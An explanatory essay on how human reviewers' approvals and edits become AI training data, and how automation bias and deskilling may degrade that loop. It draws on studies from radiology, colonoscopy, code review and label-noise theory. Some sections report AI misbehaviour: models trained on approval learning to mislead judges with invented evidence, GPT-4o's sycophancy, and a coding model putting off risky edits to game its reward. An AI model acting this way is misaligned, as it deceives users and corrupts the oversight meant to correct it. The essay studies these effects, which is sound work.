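# When human review that is losing skill also trains the AI it checks

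## How does human review become training data?

Organisations that use AI to draft text, code or medical notes often have a reviewer check each draft before anyone relies on it. The reviewer approves the draft, corrects it, rejects it or ranks it against another. Developers also train the next version of the AI on these decisions, because the records accumulate during ordinary work and show what a practitioner would accept. Reviewers therefore influence the model, and reading its drafts all day may change how they review. If the work makes them worse at spotting the AI's errors, or more willing to agree with it, the next version learns from poorer data, and the same people then review its drafts.

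Airbnb, the home-rental company, built a loop of this kind into its customer support. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 support staff who answered US customers by message. For each query, the system looked up policy documents and a language model drafted two replies. The staff member recorded which reply was better and by how much, whether they adopted it and why, which documents were relevant, and what the system had failed to find. Airbnb then retrained its models on these records from more than 5,000 cases. Updates that had taken three months with labels collected offline now took weeks.

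Staff adopted the retrained system's drafts 4.5% more often than before. Because the pilot was so short, the most likely reason is that the drafts were better. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new replies about 60% of the time and the old ones 33%. But support staff also judged whether the new replies were correct, so that part of the test was not independent of the people who had trained the model. Zhao and colleagues leave the tool's effect on staff skill to future work.

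### Four routes from a review to the next model

A training signal is the data or scores that determine how a model changes in training. The most direct way to get one from a review is to treat the corrected text as the right answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents each reviewed item as a context x, the model's response y and the user's version y′. Training then raises the average of log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes y′ when given x. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) applies training to individual words. It lowers the probability of words the user deleted, raises the probability of words the user added, and reinforces words the user left alone, including any mistakes the user overlooked.

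Even a careful edit can make bad training data. Clinicians who correct an AI-drafted note often know things the model had no access to, such as a fresh lab result or an unrecorded conversation. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a deployed note-drafting product and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change based on such information. They then trained three small models on edited hospital summaries. The models' summaries became more complete, but their accuracy scores against the patient's record fell by between 0.18 and 1.45 points on a five-point scale. The models had learned to add details that their inputs didn't support. Removing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of this damage. A language model had simulated the edits, using real clinicians' summaries for content, so the size of the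 effect in a live product is unknown.

A reviewer who leaves a draft unchanged also produces training data. Misra and colleagues call this an empty edit. The same formula applies with y′ equal to y, so the model trains on its own draft as the right answer. Developers also use approval to filter other data. At Airbnb, training on replies that staff had rated clearly better raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. Restricting the data to replies that staff had also adopted raised the citation score to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718, so approval evidently added information that preference alone did not provide. The software host GitHub uses similar records from its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would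 train its models on data from individual users who did not opt out. GitHub lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" among that data and excludes data from business customers.

Rankings can train the main model indirectly. They record which output a reviewer judged better, and a developer can use these preference data to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs. Training raises the score of the preferred output above that of the other, until the gap between two scores predicts which output a reviewer would choose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how scores of this and other kinds are then used. The main model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. A reward model therefore applies the reviewers' judgement, as it was when they did the ranking, to outputs that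 no reviewer will see. Developers can also train the main model on rankings without using a reward model. Airbnb trained its reply-writing model directly on the ranked pairs. It also trained a reward model, which matched its experts' choices about 80% of the time, but used it only to evaluate replies.

Simple ratings can also serve as a reward. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, but does not say how much the ratings contributed.

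The remaining route trains on choices people make in ordinary use, so it needs no deliberate feedback. Tab, a model in Cursor's AI code editor, suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

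A suggestion's correctness affects the reward only through the programmer's decision to accept or reject it. If programmers accept a certain kind of faulty suggestion 20% of the time, showing it earns an average reward of −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. If their attention slips and they accept it 30% of the time, the average reward rises to +0.05, and the model learns to show it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it still centers on acceptance.

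These signals can change a model quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Cursor could release a new version of its larger coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, although developers still train such models mainly on simulated coding tasks. They argue that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward, because people with work to finish do not put up with it. That holds for faults users notice, but the company's own monitoring found one of the exploits they describe, a habit of asking questions to put off risky edits.

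A single edit can provide training data for several of these methods. Misra and colleagues use it as text to imitate, as a pair in which the user's version is preferred to the draft, and as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. It follows from their formulas that an overlooked error affects each method differently. If the reviewer approves a faulty draft unchanged, imitation treats it as a model answer, and the penalty is zero, the lowest possible. The pair contains two identical texts, so the model learns nothing from it.

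### Two jobs and one lapse

A reviewer in such a system both stops bad outputs and shapes the next model. These jobs can conflict. A clinician who adds a correct lab result from memory helps the patient but, unless the edit is filtered out, gives the model a misleading example. If the developer does not train on the records, as with GitHub's business customers, a careless approval does harm only once. If the developer does train on them, a reviewer who approves a wrong refund amount lets the error reach a customer and also adds it to the training data as an example of good work.

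Suppose that in one round of review, 100 of the model's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. Their catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors caught | Outputs approved | Errors left | Errors as share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |
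| 50 | 80% | 40 | 960 | 10 | 1.0% |

With error rate e and catch rate c, the share of errors among approved outputs is e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). When the catch rate halves, that share nearly triples, and the number of corrections, which show the model where it went wrong, drops from 80 to 40. The approval rate rises from 92% to 96%, as if the model had improved. Real improvement can produce the same 960 approvals, as in the bottom row, where the model makes half as many errors and the catch rate has not fallen.

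In this example, even when reviewers catch 40% of errors, the approved outputs contain fewer errors than the model's raw output, 6.3% compared with 10%. Weak review on its own slows the model's improvement. The model gets worse only if something else also happens, such as reviewers changing right answers to wrong ones because the AI suggested it.

### Why reviewers might decline

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias may have all the knowledge the task needs and fail to use it. Skill loss through disuse is a decline in the ability itself. Someone who no longer writes the replies or reads the scans unaided would do those tasks worse even with the machine switched off. Either problem lowers the catch rate, but telling a reviewer to look harder will not restore a lost skill.

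The classic account of skill loss, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice that both tasks require. People build knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and it becomes hard to retrieve when they rarely use it. She warned that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control that their successors would never acquire. Watching was also unreliable, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and they stop monitoring well once a machine has run acceptably for a long time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

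Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of operators and did not say how quickly the skill of checking text or images would fade. Unlike today's reviewers, her operators did not train the controller they watched.

### What happens to a model that learns from its own effects

A self-consuming loop is repeated training of a model on data that it or its earlier versions produced. Without enough outside information, such a loop can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* recounts an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which a small language model produced nonsense by the ninth generation, though the damage was minor when some of the original data was kept. Human review is a source of outside information because a reviewer who corrects a draft adds something the model did not have. The more often reviewers simply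 agree, the less they add, and the closer a reviewed loop comes to an unreviewed one.

The theory of models that alter their own data has a separate origin. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from a bank that predicts a loan applicant will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining means choosing the parameters that best fit the data produced under the current model, then deploying them, which changes the data again. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it already fits the data its use creates. Perdomo and colleagues stress that such a model need not be the best one available. The underlying idea is older. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025),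 economists including Modigliani had proved by 1954 that a prediction can influence an outcome and still come true as often as it should.

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment with a forecast of hospital readmission that prompts follow-up care and so prevents the readmission. In both cases the model changes what happens to the patient. With a reviewer's label, the model can change the record without changing the fact being recorded. The software's suggestion doesn't change whether a patient has a disease, but it affects what the doctor writes down.

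*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) builds its theory on that difference. In its example, a healthcare company trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, gives it to the doctors, and trains the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help. The company also tests each version by how well it matches the doctors. It lacks independent ground truth, a correct answer established without the AI or anyone it influenced, such as a biopsy result. Sühr and colleagues point out that without some effort to measure the truth, the company cannot tell steady improvement from steady decline.

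### The loop as a set of testable claims

The worry about declining review joins several claims together, and researchers can test each one separately.

1. Reviewers who work with the AI come to catch a smaller share of its errors than they did before, or than comparable colleagues who work without it. Known errors planted among the drafts would reveal this.
2. Their mistakes are correlated errors: they occur mainly where the model is also wrong, and in the same direction. Showing this takes independent ground truth for the same cases.
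3. The missed errors survive the developer's filters and reach the training data, which an audit of that data could establish.
4. A model trained on these records makes more errors than an otherwise identical model trained on the records of sharper reviewers.
5. The new model's drafts lower the catch rate further. The opposite is possible, since a visibly worse model might put people on their guard, and assigning reviewers at random to the old or new version would settle it.
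6. Approval rates and agreement between model and reviewers hold steady or rise while accuracy against independent ground truth falls.

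## What does AI help do to the labels reviewers give?

Working with an AI can make a reviewer's labels worse in three ways, each with a different remedy. A reviewer can copy a wrong suggestion the first time one appears, and hiding suggestions until the reviewer has decided would stop this at once. Reviewers can also lose skill over months, which they can remedy with practice. Even a skilled reviewer may check less because the AI produces more than anyone can read, and the remedy is more reviewers or less output. Researchers have measured copying in controlled experiments, but the evidence on skill loss and workload is mostly observational.

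### Copying a wrong suggestion

Researchers usually measure copying by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

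| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners and veterans did about equally well when the advice was right, so testing them only on those mammograms would not have revealed the veterans' greater skill. The veterans did better than the beginners when the advice was wrong, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

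The experiment had no session without AI, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge this limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the effect may differ in size in practice. An AI in routine use should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and rarer errors could make radiologists either more accurate overall or less watchful.

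In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The product's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

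The readers improved on the false alarms, correctly clearing 21% of these cases unaided and 39% with the AI. They may still have been following the software. It displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so some of its alarms were weak, and a low score may reassure a reader who would otherwise have worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with prompts scored at 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI.

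Both results have another possible explanation. Everyone read unaided first and with the AI second, and no comparison group read twice without it. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data give some evidence that the AI was responsible. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers' visual search changed only where the AI was wrong. The change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers. Hall also lists the study's reliance on one vendor's product and the readers' limited experience of working with AI as limitations.

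False alarms seem to mislead beginners most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time with or without it. Dratsch and colleagues also found that beginners were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that was higher than the true category.

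An expert can inspect a spot the AI has marked and dismiss it, but when the AI misses something there is no mark, and Taib's experienced readers apparently did not make up for that with their own search. Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

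Outside medicine, the suggestion is often a label that the software has already filled in. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators on tasks where people reasonably disagree. A language model's suggestions made the annotators more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's, but did not speed up their work. Language models also scored higher when graded against the assisted labels. Labels copied from the model were no longer an independent check on it, though they were not necessarily mistakes, because such tasks have no single right answer.

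Annotators can also use an AI without telling anyone. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% had used a language model. A developer who used those summaries as human-written training data would have trained partly on another model's output. The study covered one small task that a chatbot does easily, so it is weak evidence of how often people outsource a ranking or a correction.

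### Losing skill over months

The most widely cited evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to flag possible growths. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without the tool, comparing those from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, presents this drop as a sign that doctors do worse once the technology is taken away.

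The study was observational, which leaves room for other explanations of the drop. Nobody assigned patients at random, so those examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer growths to find. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total after the tool arrived, and hurried or tired doctors find less. Three months is also a short time for a specialist who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. A change of habit, such as waiting for the software to point something out, could produce the same drop much sooner and would probably be easier to reverse.

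Even if lost skill caused the whole fall, detecting growths without AI is only part of what a reviewer needs to do. To catch the tool's errors while using it, a reviewer must also dismiss its false alarms and notice growths it leaves unmarked, and the study measured neither ability.

Evidence from office-type work is thinner. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, as daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Self-reported confidence fell over that period, with the share who said they could solve difficult problems on their own dropping from 90.0% (roughly 18 of 20 people) to 72.7% (roughly 16 of 22).

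The survey also included four mathematical problems with known answers, and accuracy on them changed little across the three waves, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. Participants could use ChatGPT on these problems, so the scores do not measure unaided skill either. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the last, and there was no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues call the findings exploratory. Participants' confidence in checking answers to difficult problems also fell, from 85.7% to 68.1%, after rising in the second wave. Whether they became worse at checking is unknown, because nobody gave them wrong AI answers to find.

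Some reviewers may never have had the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this never-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. They also describe mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns something wrong and takes it for competence. They cite the example of an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than those of students given no explanation. The misled students' confidence was also no longer related to whether they were right.

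That experiment covered a single interaction, so it does not show that the students retained the error. If a trainee retains an error, it damages training data more than ordinary forgetting does. A reviewer who has learned the model's mistake as fact will approve it next time and may write it into a record made without AI. Hiding the model's suggestion or reducing the reviewer's workload would not help.

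### Checking less because there is more to check

Software teams review proposed changes to their code, called pull requests, before merging them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

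The table combines the change in review with the growth in the number of pull requests. Its last two columns show the study's approximate shares multiplied by 1,000 pull requests at the start and 3,100 at the end.

| What the pull request received | Share at first | Share at the end | Number at first | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 390 | 650 |
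| Human approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but those comments were spread over far more code. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI review tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

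A developer who trained on such records would have more corrections to learn from and nearly three times as many silent approvals. The records do not show how many of those approvals followed a careful reading.

The study found no sign that quality had dropped. The company merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. This is only weak evidence that review stayed as good, because lenient reviewers would also keep the merge rate steady and, as He and colleagues point out, many defects and long-term maintenance problems never lead to a reversal. Reviewers also did not seem especially trusting of AI-written code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review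 to merging. This suggests that workload, more than trust in the AI, explains the thinner review.

Other studies of code review have mixed findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five coding agents studied drew more comments on average than those from humans, even though projects merged them faster.

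It isn't clear that handing some of the review to another AI relieves human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review, or saw its comments, had less trouble keeping up with the volume. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes this difficulty. However, this is a correlation, and interviews suggest that the teams that turn to AI review are already overloaded.

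### Do reviewers err where the AI errs?

The number of mistakes in the labels matters less for training than which cases they fall on. When a reviewer approves or corrects a draft, every error the reviewer misses is one the AI made, whether the reviewer was too trusting, out of practice or short of time. Reviewers add mistakes of their own only when they make bad corrections. By contrast, a radiologist who assigns a category to a scan could, in principle, be wrong on any case.

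In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, mistakes clustered on the 12 of 40 test mammograms that came with wrong AI advice. The accuracy figures imply that a typical inexperienced reader misjudged about 15 of the 40, including nearly 10 of those 12. If the mistakes had been spread evenly, fewer than five would have fallen there. The very experienced readers made about 11 or 12 mistakes, more than half of them on the same 12 mammograms.

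Some of this overlap would exist without copying, because an image that misleads a model can also mislead a person. Before Taib's readers saw any AI output, they wrongly recalled 79% of the cases on which the software would raise a false alarm. Separating the AI's influence from shared difficulty therefore requires an unaided reading of the same cases. It also helps to check which wrong answer the reviewer gave. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion.

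Developers often ask several people to label the same item and take the majority answer, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. This works only if each person is more likely than not to be right. Suppose three readers independently judge a cancer that the AI missed. Without AI help, each has a 71% chance of detecting it, the figure from Taib and colleagues, so a single reader misses 29% of such cancers and the majority misses 20%. With AI help, each has a 39% chance, so a single reader misses 61% and the majority misses 66%. The extra readers then make the labels worse, and a model trained on those labels would learn to call such cancers normal.

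AI help can still improve the labels as a whole. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their viewing time on suspicious areas. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists took part and half of the 150 cases had cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' detection rate toward that of breast specialists. The gain is probably largest when, as here, the AI is better at the task than the person using it.

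Readers could be copying the AI heavily and still produce these results, because a good AI is right about most cases. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten, and its help lowers readers' sensitivity on those missed cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's study. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine would make up for the loss, since 0.9 × 3.6 is roughly 0.1 × 32. A larger gain would make the labels more accurate overall, but more of the remaining mistakes would match the AI's. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an example from pathology in which this seems to have happened. An AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

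## How do reviewers' mistakes change what the model learns?

Developers can train good models on labels that contain many mistakes if the mistakes are random, because random mistakes largely cancel out and collecting more data can make up for them. But if the mistakes are correlated, so that reviewers tend to accept the same wrong answer, the model learns that the answer is right, and more labels from the same reviewers reinforce the error.

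### What random mistakes cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong. They imagine a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, notes who was smuggling, and looks for a rule based on appearance that fits the notes. Some notes are wrong, because a search can miss hidden goods or implicate an innocent traveller. Angluin and Laird assume that each note has the same probability r of being wrong, independently of the others.

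Even the perfect rule then disagrees with a share r of the notes. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a share d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r of the notes, which equals r + d(1 − 2r). As long as r is below one half, the perfect rule still fits best, but its lead over the worse rule shrinks from d to d(1 − 2r). The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so learning the better rule takes roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples as it would if the notes had no mistakes.

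| Labels wrong at random | Share of the lead that remains | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

If tired reviewers' random error rate rose from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 1.8 times as many labels to train the model equally well. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so adding more would not help.

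The same factor appears in training on preference data. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) borrow this model of noise from earlier work on classification by Natarajan and others. They prove that, for a simplified language model with d adjustable parameters trained on n recorded choices, the error in the trained parameters is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2r). To keep that bound constant as r rises, n must again grow as 1/(1 − 2r)². Their proof assumes that the flips are random and that the developer knows r, which in practice the developer has to estimate.

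### How choices become scores

A reward model has to turn choices between two outputs into a score for each. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a reviewer preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. Working backwards, if reviewers prefer A a share p of the time, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

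Suppose reviewers prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time. The gap between the answers' scores is then ln 9, or 2.20. If 20% of the recorded choices are flipped at random, the better answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, and the gap falls to 1.05. The better answer still has the higher score. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the general case. Flipping a fraction r of the choices at random multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2r, which here reduces it from 40 points to 24. The sign of that distance cannot change while r is below one half.

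Next, suppose one of the answers is wrong but persuasive, and reviewers prefer it 70% of the time. The gap is then ln(30/70), or −0.85, so the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score. With 100 comparisons, the developer would usually see between 61% and 79% of choices go to the wrong answer. With 10,000, the range would narrow to between 69% and 71%. The extra data gives a more precise estimate of what reviewers prefer, but the reward model still favors the wrong answer.

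Training the main model on these scores can widen the difference. Under the standard training objective, which Chowdhury and colleagues set out, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Lowering the setting β lets the scores move the model further from its starting behaviour. The table assumes the model was equally likely to give either answer before training.

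| Preference data | Score gap in favour of the right answer | Odds of right to wrong, β = 1 | Odds of right to wrong, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2.20 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 20% random flips | +1.05 | 2.8 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| Persuasive wrong answer | −0.85 | 1 to 2.3 | 1 to 5.4 |

If labels contain random flips, a developer can undo most of their effect by lowering β, which gives 8.1 to 1, close to the 9 to 1 that clean labels give at β = 1. If the scores have the wrong sign, lowering β makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

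### Mistakes that gather in one kind of case

The overall rate of mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Suppose persuasive wrong answers appear in 7% of comparisons, and reviewers choose them 70% of the time but make no other mistakes. About 5% of the labels are wrong, yet a reward model that can recognise such answers learns to rank them above correct ones. In the earlier example, 20% of the choices were wrong, but the reward model still learned the correct ranking.

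Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, explain in geometric terms how random errors differ from errors that depend on an answer's features. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of features such as its accuracy and the confidence of its tone. Under suitable symmetry assumptions, randomly flipping preference labels shrinks all the weights by the same factor, without changing any ranking. Flips that depend on a feature change the weights relative to one another. If reviewers pick the more confident answer when it is wrong, the weight on confidence grows at the expense of accuracy. Luo and colleagues show that such flips can turn the learned weights away from the true direction even when they are a minority of the labels.

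A reward model can learn what kind of wrong answer reviewers accept only if it can distinguish those answers from others. A very crude model might treat persuasive wrong answers like any others, and the reviewers' mistakes would then average out with the correct labels. Large language models can pick up on length, tone and style, so they can probably make the distinction.

Reviews also can't teach a model to tell good drafts of one kind from bad ones if reviewers approve them all. *Label Noise* (2024) uses an extreme version of this problem in a proof, where one type of input always gets the same recorded label, whatever its true label is. A learner can then only guess the right answer for that input, because the recorded labels give no information about it.

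Non-random mistakes can do much more harm than random ones. Angluin and Laird compare their results with a model of malicious error, in which an adversary chooses and labels some of the examples. They cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error below 5% if the adversary controls 5% of the examples. With random mistakes, a learner can reach that accuracy even when 40% of the labels are wrong. Reviewers' shared mistakes should usually do less harm than an adversary's. But reviewers who rely on an AI tend to be wrong where it is wrong, so their mistakes aren't random and the guarantee for random mistakes doesn't cover them.

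### Can training make wrong answers more persuasive?

The 70% in the example may change. When a model is rewarded for approval, persuading reviewers may be easier than being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward derived from people's judgements.

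The study used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which was counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

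None of the reward came from these reviewers. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually tried only a couple of simple tests.

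| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from the model failing different problems. Training barely improved its correctness. The share of wrong programs that reviewers caught fell from about 70% to 52%, although the reviewers had lost no skill and spent slightly longer on each program than before. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests reviewers thought of. On the questions, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted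 itself less. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they found that the study's code cut the passages to 482 tokens, and estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be correct.

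Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the question task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

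They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a deliberate part of the design, since real reviewers often lack time to check a long source. That fairly describes some reviewing, including approvals by people who never open the source document. The original results show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained under such conditions, but they are weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward can depend on the facts.

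### When users liked the wrong change

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead people. They say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators. The best-documented case of user approval distorting a product's behaviour is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic.

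The thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward were partly useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour more agreeable answers. If many users share that preference, averaging their ratings preserves it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a shortage of ratings is unlikely to explain the sycophancy.

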